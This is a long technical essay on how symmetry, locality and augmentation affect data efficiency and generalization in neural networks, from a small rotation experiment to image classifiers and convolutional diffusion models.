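Adly set out to measure the |G|-fold saving in ordinary neural networks, after observing that researchers cite it more often than they test it. The inputs are points in a flat ring. The label alternates between 1 and 0 around the ring, so the 1s form n equal petals and turning the ring by 1/n of a circle leaves every label unchanged. The number of petals, from 1 to 12, sets the size of the symmetry. Adly then added 5 per cent label noise.

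Five kinds of model used the same small network, with 1,185 weights:

- The plain network had no constraint.
- The symmetric network, which Adly calls equivariant, ran on n rotated copies of each point and averaged the outputs.
- The wrong-group network did the same with rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle. This is a *wrong-group control*, a model with a constraint of the same size and cost whose transformations don't match the task.
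- The regularised network had a penalty on large weights, set to restrict it about as much as the symmetry did.
- The augmented network trained on all n copies but received only one at test time.

Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80 per cent validation accuracy. The sizes doubled from 50 to 6,400 points. All five models needed 50 points for one petal and 200 for two. The table shows how they differed from three petals on. In it, "never" means that no size tested was enough.

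| Petals | Symmetric | Plain | Wrong-group | Regularised | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 100 | never |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 200 | never |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 800 | never |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | never | never |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never | never | never |

With 12 petals, the symmetric network needed a sixteenth of the plain network's data, compared with the predicted twelfth. To combine the results, Adly plotted the saving against the number of petals, n, on logarithmic scales. A saving equal to n would give a slope of 1. The measured slope was 1.28, so each doubling of n multiplied the saving by about 2.4.

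The 1.28 figure is very uncertain. The training sizes doubled at each step, so every measured saving had to be a power of two. Resampling the seven petal counts gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.92 to 2.05. Adly also lists a wider interval beside the 1.28, from −0.63 to 1.72, but it comes from a separate replication with a different training procedure, where the mean slope was 0.54. That interval resamples the individual runs as well as the petal counts, and it includes zero, which would mean no relation between the saving and n. In the replication, the saving with 12 petals was only twofold, and the slope fell from 0.96 for an accuracy target of 70 per cent to 0.14 for a target of 85 per cent.

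Another run used finer steps between training sizes, which should have removed the rounding problem. It gave a slope of −0.82 with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, which Adly calls inconclusive. The run covered only three petal counts, and its largest training set, 1,600 points, was too small for the plain network to reach the target with eight petals.

Adly describes the study as exploratory. The original plan was to measure how each model's data needs changed with n, but Adly switched to comparing models after the first results showed that every model needed more data as the number of petals grew. Adly also did not register the plan with an outside body. Still, in both the main experiment and the replication, the correct symmetry reduced the data needed by a factor of 2 to 16 in every task with four or more petals. It did not reduce total computation much, because the symmetric network processes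 n copies of each point.

### The wrong-group control

With three petals, the wrong-group network needed 16 times as much data as the plain network. With four, six or eight, it needed four times as much, and with 12 it never reached the target. The regularised network did no better than the plain one. So the symmetric network's advantage came from its rotations matching the task, and a constraint of similar strength without that match did not save data.

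Adly reports the harm from the wrong symmetry as the study's most reliable finding, but the interval cited for it, 0.79 to 3.26, compares the wrong symmetry with the correct one. Comparing the wrong symmetry with no constraint gives a slope of −0.77 and an interval of −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. But a slope is a poor measure of this harm, since a wrong symmetry that always quadrupled the data needed would have a slope of zero. The table is better evidence, because the wrong-group network did worse than the plain one in all five tasks with three or more petals.

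The size of the penalty probably depends on the choice of angle, and a different mismatch might do less damage. Each wrong rotation shifts the petal pattern by 0.7 of a petal spacing, so the 12 copies in the largest task are spread almost evenly over the pattern's cycle and nearly cancel out. Their average has about a tenth of the original pattern's strength. The rotations also don't form a group, because repeating them produces angles outside the set, so the network blurs its inputs without being exactly invariant to anything.

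Learning procedures can also have unhelpful symmetries. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, consider kernels that compare images only by the overall match between their lists of pixel values. Scrambling all the training and test images with the same rotation in the space of pixel values makes them unrecognisable but doesn't change the predictions. The method therefore can't use anything the scrambling destroys, such as which pixels are neighbours. They found that learning was most efficient when the learner's symmetries were compatible with those of the data.

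### Why augmentation matched the built-in symmetry

Adly's augmented network failed on almost every task when it received one copy of each test point. In the replication, Adly also averaged the outputs over all n copies of each point, and the network's validation accuracy was then identical to the symmetric network's at every stage of training in all 245 matched runs.

Adly's augmented network and the symmetric network are the same model, because both average the outputs for the n copies before calculating the training error. This probably also explains the failure on single copies, since training required only the average to be right, not each output. Ordinary augmentation calculates a separate error for each copy, so the failure is weak evidence against it. Adly notes that the exact match applies only to networks that average their final outputs, not to those with equivariant layers inside.

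Ordinary augmentation falls between these cases. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether to build symmetries in or learn them from augmented data. Augmentation can make an ensemble of networks exactly equivariant, but a single trained network only approximately so. This fits Wang's results, where augmentation over all orientations reduced the unconstrained network's error in unseen orientations to between 1.06 and 1.46 times its error in familiar ones.

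Partial augmentation can leave large gaps in accuracy. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* trained networks on handwritten digits in eight orientations, but never showed them one of the digits upright. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images closely tracked training accuracy, but accuracy on the missing upright digit was far lower, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Adding more orientations, which placed neighbouring views closer together, helped.

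### Symmetric labels with asymmetric data

Most of these results assume that transformed inputs are as common as the originals. This is often false of real data, even when the labels are symmetric. For example, an upside-down chair is still labeled a chair, but most chairs in a dataset are upright. In the addition example, suppose a model predicts 14 for 5 + 9 and 16 for 9 + 5. If the test contains only 5 + 9, averaging the two predictions to get 15 raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

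Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, detect this asymmetry by splitting a dataset in half, applying a random transformation to each item in one half, and training a small network to tell the halves apart. They measure its accuracy on held-out items prepared the same way. If the original data are already symmetric, the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent. If every item has a single standard orientation, it is 1 − 1/(2|G|), because one random transformation in |G| leaves the item unchanged. This is 87.5 per cent for the four quarter turns of an image and 100 per cent for arbitrary rotations in three dimensions.

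Every benchmark tested was strongly asymmetric. The classifier was right 86.9 per cent of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 93.9 per cent on ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional models of everyday objects. On two sets of molecules, QM7b and QM9, it was right 89.7 and 98.3 per cent of the time. Molecules have no natural upright position, but the software that generated or processed these ones had apparently lined them up. In a collection of crystals written as text, a classifier distinguished the original order of the atoms from a shuffled one 95 per cent of the time.

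Lawrence and colleagues then compared models on test data in the original orientations. The QM7b figures are errors in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, in thousandths of an atomic unit.

| Dataset | No symmetry | Augmented in training | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (accuracy) | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 (accuracy) | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM7b dipole (error) | 100 | 52 | 41 |

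Symmetry reduced performance on ModelNet40 by 16 to 18 percentage points, but building it in more than halved the error on QM7b. On QM9, augmentation or built-in symmetry helped or did little harm for nearly all properties. The classifier's accuracy was high on all three datasets, so it can't predict by itself whether symmetry will help.

Whether an item's orientation predicts its label seems to matter more. Lawrence and colleagues measured this by predicting the label from only a rough estimate of orientation, taken from an untrained equivariant network. On ModelNet40 this gave 12.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 8.9 per cent after random rotation. On the QM9 properties, random rotation made the predictions only 2 to 5 per cent worse. In an extreme case, they turned each QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along a fixed axis. Random rotation then more than tripled the error of the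 prediction from orientation alone, and a full model without built-in symmetry beat the equivariant one.

One possible reason symmetry helped so much with molecules that were already lined up is that their small parts were not. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods of atoms, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3 to 65.9 per cent. A network that recognises the same small group of atoms in any orientation could benefit from this, although they note that cause and effect are hard to establish. ModelNet40 shapes also lose most of their asymmetry when cut into very small patches, so the orientation of small parts can't fully explain the difference between the datasets.

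In their theoretical results for linear regression, training on all transformed copies helps on average even if the data are asymmetric, when there are more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights. In the earlier case of 20 inputs and 41 examples with symmetric data, this training lowers the error from 1.00σ² to 0.026σ², while test-time averaging lowers it to 0.05σ². But with asymmetric data, the error from test-time averaging can grow without limit. A model fitted to such data may rely on two features that always occur together, and averaging removes one of them after the weights have been set.

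Augmentation can also hurt when there are more input features than training examples. Suppose the answer depends on a feature that rotation doesn't affect, and a second feature closely tracks the first in the data but changes under rotation. An unconstrained model can use both as separate measurements of the same quantity. Augmentation makes the second measurement useless, and in some conditions this makes the predictions noisier.

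On ModelNet40, the model without symmetry scored 78.1 per cent and the equivariant model scored 60.1 per cent. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects at random, the accuracy of the model without symmetry fell to 16.9 per cent, whereas the equivariant model's score applies to any orientation. The unrotated test set shares the training set's alignment, so the 78.1 per cent overstates how well the model without symmetry recognises objects in arbitrary orientations.

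## What do image classifiers owe to convolution and pooling?

As with Wang's models of physical systems, testing a rotation-invariant classifier on rotated objects confirms its symmetry but shows nothing more about what it has learned. Researchers still present these scores as evidence of generalization. Ordinary image networks raise a similar problem, because convolution and pooling build useful structure into them before training starts.

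### Rotated test sets for three-dimensional shapes

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, which most networks receive as clouds of points. *Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning* (2019) tests networks in three ways. In z/z, training and test objects are rotated only around the vertical axis. In SO3/SO3, both are rotated in any direction. In z/SO3, training objects are rotated only around the vertical axis, but test objects are rotated in any direction. Ordinary networks generally fail this third test.

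An exactly invariant network must get the same score on z/z and z/SO3. Its SO3/SO3 score should also match, apart from random differences between training runs, because rotating the training objects doesn't affect its training. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) states that an exactly invariant classifier should satisfy an equality of this kind, yet it also describes z/SO3 as a direct test of generalization to unseen orientations. For an exactly invariant network, z/SO3 only tests whether the programmers implemented the symmetry correctly.

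*Learning Rotation-Invariant Representations of Point Clouds Using Aligned Edge Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a score of 91.0 per cent on arbitrarily rotated objects, whether or not the training objects were also arbitrarily rotated, and concludes that the method generalizes well to unseen rotations. If the network is exactly invariant, the two scores had to match. The level of the scores is more informative. Three other networks designed for rotation invariance scored between 86.4 and 87.1 per cent, so the newer network's lead probably comes from better recognition of shapes. The test objects were also different from the training objects, so a network that had only memorised the training objects in every rotation would have had to guess.

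The rotated test is useful when a network's symmetry may be only approximate. Spherical CNN, a network designed to be equivariant to all rotations, lost a lot of accuracy on z/SO3 in *Endowing Deep 3D Models with Rotation Invariance Based on Principal Component Analysis* (2019). *A Rotation-Invariant Framework for Deep Point Cloud Analysis* (2020) also found a drop for SFCNN and attributed it to spherical convolutions that are not purely invariant.

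### Convolution with random filters

A more direct way to see what an architecture contributes is to leave its filters at their random starting values and train only a simple classifier on their outputs. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why this sometimes works well. They cite an earlier result in which a single layer of random convolutional filters with pooling reached 53 per cent accuracy on photographs in 101 categories. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2 per cent.

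Saxe and colleagues studied units that apply one filter at every position in a small region, square the responses and add them up. They proved that a regular wave pattern at the filter's strongest frequency excites such a unit nearly as much as any input of equal strength can, and that the wave's starting point hardly matters. Even with a random filter, the unit therefore detects texture of a particular fineness and tolerates small shifts, and both properties help with recognising objects.

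One experiment isolated the effect of convolution by comparing random convolutional networks with matching networks that used a different random filter at each location. Over 11 designs, the convolutional versions were more accurate by an average of 3.8 percentage points on grey images from NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and 1.5 points on grey images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. These gaps are small compared with the architecture's total benefit. On the CIFAR-10 images, a linear classifier got 28.2 per cent right from raw pixels and 53.2 per cent from the best random convolutional network. Most of that gain probably came from filtering small regions, squaring and pooling, which the non-convolutional networks also did.

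Training the filters improved every design, and the best trained network reached 59.5 per cent on the same images. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. On the full NORB set, a random network with 48 filters scored 95.2 per cent, compared with 94.4 for an earlier convolutional network with trained filters and 97.2 for the best method listed. Saxe and colleagues recommended reporting the random-weight score alongside the trained one to show how much the learning added.

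### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists record the brain's responses to a set of images, then test how well a network's internal activity predicts those responses. If an untrained network predicts them well, the match can't be evidence that the brain and the network learned similar things.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and fully connected networks in 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they greatly increased the number of random features in each network's last layer and fitted a linear map from those features to recordings from single neurons in macaques and to brain scans of people. Adding features improved the predictions of all three architectures, but it helped the convolutional networks far more.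 In some cases they rivalled AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, at predicting activity in a high-level visual area in monkeys. In people, they came close to AlexNet in early visual areas but reached only about 70 per cent of its performance in higher ones.

The convolutional networks performed much worse without the non-linear step between layers, and also when the pixels were scrambled so that each filter received scattered points instead of a small patch. If the scrambling was the same for every image, the scrambling test resembles a wrong-group control, because the network still slides shared filters across its input, but a shift of the scrambled input no longer corresponds to a shift of the scene. But scrambling also destroys local detail, so the result can't separate the benefit of shift symmetry from the benefit of looking at small neighbourhoods.

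The best untrained network was far worse than AlexNet at classifying scenes, even with a trained linear classifier on top, so testing how well a network predicts brain responses can't replace testing how well it recognises images. Training also seems to matter for predicting the higher visual areas. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that, compared with untrained networks, trained ones accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variation in the human inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. Once trained and fitted to the brain data, all the architectures did equally well.

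A random network's score can still depend on fitting to data if researchers use that score to choose the network's design. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional designs that match brain data, and the best designs, with random weights, outperformed pretrained classifiers. Convolution alone doesn't explain their scores, because the search fitted the architecture to the brain data, rather than the weights.

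*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network matched human V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one, but this claim has not held up. The comparison measured how much the network's responses differed between the two images in each pair, did the same for the brain's responses, and correlated the two sets of differences. The untrained network's classification accuracy was 10 per cent, which is chance for ten categories, and the trained network's was 75 per cent.

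Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced that finding to a choice in preparing the brain data. Each small volume of brain tissue in a scan has its own average response. If these averages stay in the data, the comparison mainly reflects how strongly each image drives the area overall, which in V1 depends on contrast. The untrained network had more of this contrast-related structure. Subtracting the averages cut its lead in correlation from 0.030 to 0.005. When Leutenegger fitted a linear map from the networks' features to the brain responses, the trained network was ahead in both datasets, and for all eight people in the larger one.

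In the coarsest version of the fitted test on the first dataset, a much simpler model beat both networks. It used two numbers per image, for brightness and local contrast, and predicted V1 with a median correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's 32 features. A comparison with an untrained network is therefore incomplete without an even simpler baseline. This doesn't refute the results of Kazemian and colleagues, who used much wider networks and also fitted a linear map.

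### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a trained network can classify images without using any information about how their parts fit together. They modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so that each of its final features depends on only a small square of the image. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores each square as evidence for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and averages the scores over the image. This makes the network insensitive to how the squares are arranged and to where the whole object is.

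Brendel and Bethge used patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, from images 224 pixels wide. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. Accuracy was 80.5 per cent with 17-pixel patches, the same as AlexNet's, and 87.6 per cent with 33-pixel patches. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.1 per cent, based on the error rate listed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). Letting the network combine information across the whole image therefore added only about 4.5 points to the 33-pixel result.

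The BagNets still had to learn which patches are typical of each category. Their scores are a reason to doubt that a classifier with high ImageNet accuracy must recognize whole shapes. A BagNet often identifies the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up against a greenish background. An image of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle. However, BagNets do use the shapes of small parts, since a 33-pixel patch can contain a beak or an eye.

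It is unclear whether ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local texture but not overall arrangement. VGG-16, another standard convolutional network, still got 79.4 per cent right, compared with 90.1 per cent of the originals, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard. However, the algorithm matches statistics of a network's internal activity, so it may preserve exactly what VGG-16 relies on, and it doesn't work with ResNets. In a second test, they masked separate parts of an image one at a time and then together. For a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the joint effect if the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks. The BagNet scores therefore show that ImageNet can be largely solved from patches,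 but not that the best classifiers solve it that way.

### Measuring shift invariance

BagNets ignore the arrangement of patches by design, but convolutional networks in general can change their answer when an object moves slightly, even though many descriptions assume they ignore its position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this by moving 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel. The chance that a network's top answer changed was about 5 to 14 per cent when they shifted a crop of the original picture, and approached 30 per cent in some tests where they placed a shrunken picture on a larger background.

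Image classifiers lose shift invariance mainly through subsampling, which keeps only some of the positions in a layer's output to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps every second position. If the eye is at an even position, the response survives, but after a shift of one pixel it disappears. Pooling over the whole image can't recover it, so pooling no longer guarantees shift invariance. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic image transformations.

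In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested networks on large shifts. They placed small pictures at the left edge of a black canvas, trained networks until they got at least 95 per cent right, and then moved the same pictures around the canvas. Every test item was a shifted training item, so orbit coverage was complete and a symmetric memoriser would have scored close to 100 per cent. AlexNet and VGG16 scored at chance when they started from random weights. Of the seven networks tested, only DenseNet-121 consistently did well on most of the datasets without earlier training. Adding pooling over the whole image to VGG16 raised its accuracy to 98 per cent, but ResNet-50 did poorly even though it already has such pooling, and Biscione and Bowers could not fully explain why.

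Pretraining on ImageNet made every network better at recognising the moved pictures. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the networks learned to ignore position because standard training crops each photograph at random, which moves the objects around. This ability was easy to disrupt. Some networks had learned to recognise objects from the ShapeNet dataset all over the canvas with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but after further training with the objects in one place, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6 per cent.

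If training supplies much of the invariance, an architecture without convolution might learn as much of it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their measure is the rate at which a network's output starts to change when its input starts to move:

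d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

Here Tₜ shifts or rotates the image x by an amount t, and T₋ₜ undoes that movement in the output. The formula gives zero for an equivariant network. A classifier's category scores have no movement to undo, so for them the formula measures how fast the scores change as the image moves. Gruver and colleagues square the result and average it over the outputs and images. Because t can be a fraction of a pixel, the measure detects errors that whole-pixel shifts miss.

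Among classifiers of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers, and some transformers were more equivariant. More accurate models of all kinds tended to be more equivariant. Blurring before subsampling, a known fix for convolutional networks, reduced the equivariance error, but larger models, more data or better training methods could reduce it more. A layer-by-layer analysis found that the simple non-linear functions both kinds of network apply to each value also introduce error. These functions create detail too fine for the pixel grid, which then appears as false coarse detail that moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts.

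The measure describes small movements, so a low value does not guarantee that a network will recognise an object on the far side of an image. In both convolutional networks and transformers, the learned equivariance was weaker on new images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images, which were unlike either. An image classifier can therefore be convolutional without being exactly shift-invariant, and attributing part of its score to shift symmetry requires measuring how shift-invariant the trained network is.

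### Excessive invariance

A network's output can also stay the same when an image changes so much that its correct label changes. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance. An exactly rotation-invariant network has this problem by design if it must tell a 6 from a 9, which looks like an upside-down 6. Other networks acquire it in training.

To find what a trained classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that they could run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, uses the first 1,000 to score the ImageNet categories, and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same category scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as standard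 classifiers, and a search also found approximate pairs of this kind for an ordinary ResNet-152.

In a simpler task, the network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached perfect accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues found directions in which they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. An ordinary held-out set is unlikely to contain such points, because it comes from the same source as the training data.

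Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network only for predicting the label, so the network can ignore relevant features once a few are enough. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the main network ignored, and trained the main network to prevent this. A more common kind of robustness training can worsen the problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to keep their answers under any small change to an image were more likely than undefended ones to miss small changes that alter the correct label.

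## Can an image generator produce new images from locality and translation symmetry alone?

Many image generators also use convolution. They have no held-out labels to predict, so the usual sign that a generator has generalized is that its images differ from all its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this novelty in small convolutional networks to translation symmetry (equivariance to shifts) and *locality* (each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input). They used these two properties and the training images to predict the individual images that trained networks would produce.

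### What a diffusion model learns

The generators in this study are diffusion models. Training mixes each image with random noise and teaches a network to estimate the noise. The noisy version is √a times the image plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it.

A network that estimates the noise also estimates the *score function*. At a given noisy image, the score function points in the direction that most rapidly increases the image's probability under the distribution of noisy training images. It is proportional to the negative of the average noise that could have turned a training image into this noisy one.

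For a finite training set, the perfect score function has an exact formula. Every noisy image started as one of the training images, and each training image has some probability of being the source. The perfect score pulls the noisy image towards each training image in proportion to that probability.

Suppose the training set contains two one-pixel images, with values −1 and 1, and the current noisy value is 0.2. At a = 0.5, the probability that the source was 1 is 64 per cent. At a = 0.9, when most of the noise has gone, the same value gives a probability of 98 per cent. By then the value will also have moved towards 1, which raises the probability further. This feedback makes the process end at a single training image.

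A diffusion model that learned the perfect score could therefore only reproduce its training images. Any new image comes from the network's failure to fully optimize its training objective. Random errors would be unlikely to produce sensible images, so Kamb and Ganguli looked for constraints that would make a network miss the optimum systematically.

### Symmetry, locality and both together

They calculated the best score estimate, in the sense of the lowest mean squared error, for a model that has to obey each constraint.

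With equivariance alone, the best estimate is the perfect score function for a larger training set that contains every shifted copy of every image. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 such copies if its edges wrap around. The model can generate only these copies, so it is the generative counterpart of a symmetric memoriser. Kamb and Ganguli proved the same result for other groups of transformations, such as the rotations built into some molecule generators.

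With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of probabilities, which depend only on the patch around it. Distant parts of the picture can therefore come from different training images, for example the top left corner from one photograph and the bottom right from another. However, each patch must stay in the same location it had in its training image.

With both constraints, a patch can come from any location in any training image. Kamb and Ganguli call this model the equivariant local score machine. Its estimate of the score at pixel x is

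M(x) = Σₚ W(p) × (√a·p₀ − y(x)) / (1 − a)

Here y is the noisy image and y(x) is its value at pixel x. The sum runs over every training patch p, taken from every location in every training image, and p₀ is the central pixel of p. Each term pulls y(x) towards the central pixel of one training patch. W(p) is the probability that this patch was the source:

W(p) = exp(−‖yₓ − √a·p‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σₚ′ exp(−‖yₓ − √a·p′‖² / 2(1 − a))

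In this formula, yₓ is the patch of the noisy image centred on x, and ‖yₓ − √a·p‖² is the sum of the squared differences between its pixels and those of the shrunken training patch. The denominator adds up the same expression for every training patch p′, so the probabilities total 1. If the patches are whole images in their original positions, the formula becomes the perfect score.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic. In their simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel of the finished picture must then have the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, and a picture 32 pixels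 wide with wraparound edges allows about 4.9 million such patterns. None of them is in the training set, but a generator that produces them has stored only two patches, so novelty alone is weak evidence that a generator has learned how the parts of an image fit together.

### Predicting individual pictures

The theory has no weights to train, but it needs a patch size for each stage of generation. Kamb and Ganguli chose the sizes that made the theory's score estimates best match those of a trained network. In every case the patches started large and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels as the noise decreased.

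They tested two convolutional architectures without attention. In their small ResNet, each output pixel can depend on at most a 17 by 17 patch of input pixels, while in their U-Net it can depend on the whole image. They gave the theory and the network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², where 1 is a perfect match. The memorising column uses the perfect score function, which can only produce training images.

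| Network | Dataset | Memorising | Locality only | Locality and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
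| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Memorised pictures score 0.80 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, so the 0.93 for the U-Net is less impressive than it looks. The CIFAR-10 results are the most convincing because the theory scores more than twice as high as memorised pictures do.

Most of the improvement comes from locality. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, locality raises the match from 0.42 to 0.90, and symmetry adds only 0.05. One reason symmetry adds so little is that it is not exact in these networks. They fill the area outside the picture with zeros, so a patch near the edge contains information about its position. The theory accounts for this by matching edge patches only with edge patches. When Kamb and Ganguli trained ResNets with wraparound edges, which make the symmetry exact, symmetry mattered more, raising the match on MNIST from 0.36 to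 0.77. But these networks' pictures looked more like textures than digits, so the broken symmetry at the edges seems to have helped the ordinary networks draw digits.

Translation symmetry made the prediction worse for the U-Net on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the photographs, and because the U-Net processes the whole picture, it can determine where each pixel is. It generated better-structured faces than the ResNet did.

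For the network with attention, which someone else had trained, the theory used the ResNet's patch sizes and still reached 0.77. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to produce a coherent object and a smooth background where the theory produced a mosaic. The theory can't explain this difference, since attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. The abstract for Kamb's talk *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports that the theory also predicts more powerful diffusion models early in their training.

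### Extra sleeves and trouser legs

Image generators are known for drawing people with the wrong number of fingers or limbs. The convolutional networks trained on FashionMNIST made similar mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. Images generated from the same noise using the theory had the same mistakes.

Generated trousers can have the wrong number of legs because, during roughly the last third of generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide. A region that could become a trouser leg develops according to its immediate surroundings, which don't show how many legs the picture already has. Each leg closely matches legs in the training data, but the whole garment doesn't match the garments there. Brendel and Bethge's patch-based classifier has the same limitation.

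*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It divides the removal of noise into an early and a late phase, separated by a narrow transition in which purely local methods must fail. Experiments on MNIST located this transition. Kamb and Ganguli's explanation is well supported for small networks without attention, where their theory reproduces individual errors. They did not test it on large commercial generators, whose extra fingers may have other causes.

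### Does locality come from the network or from the data?

Kamb and Ganguli treat locality as a property of convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks learn it from the training images. They start from the best possible linear method for removing noise, known as the Wiener filter. It splits a picture into patterns in which pixels tend to vary together, and it keeps a fraction

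λ² / (λ² + σ²)

of each pattern, where λ² is the pattern's variance in the training data and σ² is the variance of the noise. If a pattern varies four times as much as the noise, the filter keeps 80 per cent of it. In varied photographs, the strongest patterns are broad and smooth, so when there is a lot of noise, each output pixel depends on a wide area. As the noise decreases, the filter keeps finer patterns too, and the area shrinks. The filter therefore becomes local without any convolution.

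To see whether networks behave the same way, Lukoianov and colleagues mapped which input pixels influence a given output pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar maps, which resembled the filter's. The transformer's attention layers can link any two parts of a picture, so its architecture doesn't force it to be local. On centred photographs of faces, the U-Net's maps were not local. For example, the map for a pixel near one eye followed correlations across both eyes.

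They then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 training image, in a random colour each time, and trained a new U-Net. The pixels of the W now varied together across the dataset, and a W appeared in the network's map. This is strong evidence that convolution doesn't by itself make a U-Net local.

The experiment's result doesn't extend to every convolutional network. A U-Net can use the whole picture, so the data can determine how much of it matters, but Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet can't use anything outside a window of 17 by 17 pixels. The architecture sets an upper limit on the patch size, and the data seem to determine the size within that limit. Kamb and Ganguli said they could not predict their patch sizes in advance, so the data-based account both challenges their theory and fills a gap in it.

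Lukoianov and colleagues also built their own predictor, which replaces square patches with a different mask for each pixel, calculated from the Wiener filter. The table shows its average r² with a trained U-Net. The last row shows how well a second U-Net, trained from a different random start, matched the first.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
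| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.303 | 0.831 | 0.402 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Second U-Net | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

The new predictor did best on all three datasets. Lukoianov and colleagues write that the linear filter beats all the earlier methods, but it scored slightly below the patch theory on CelebA-HQ.

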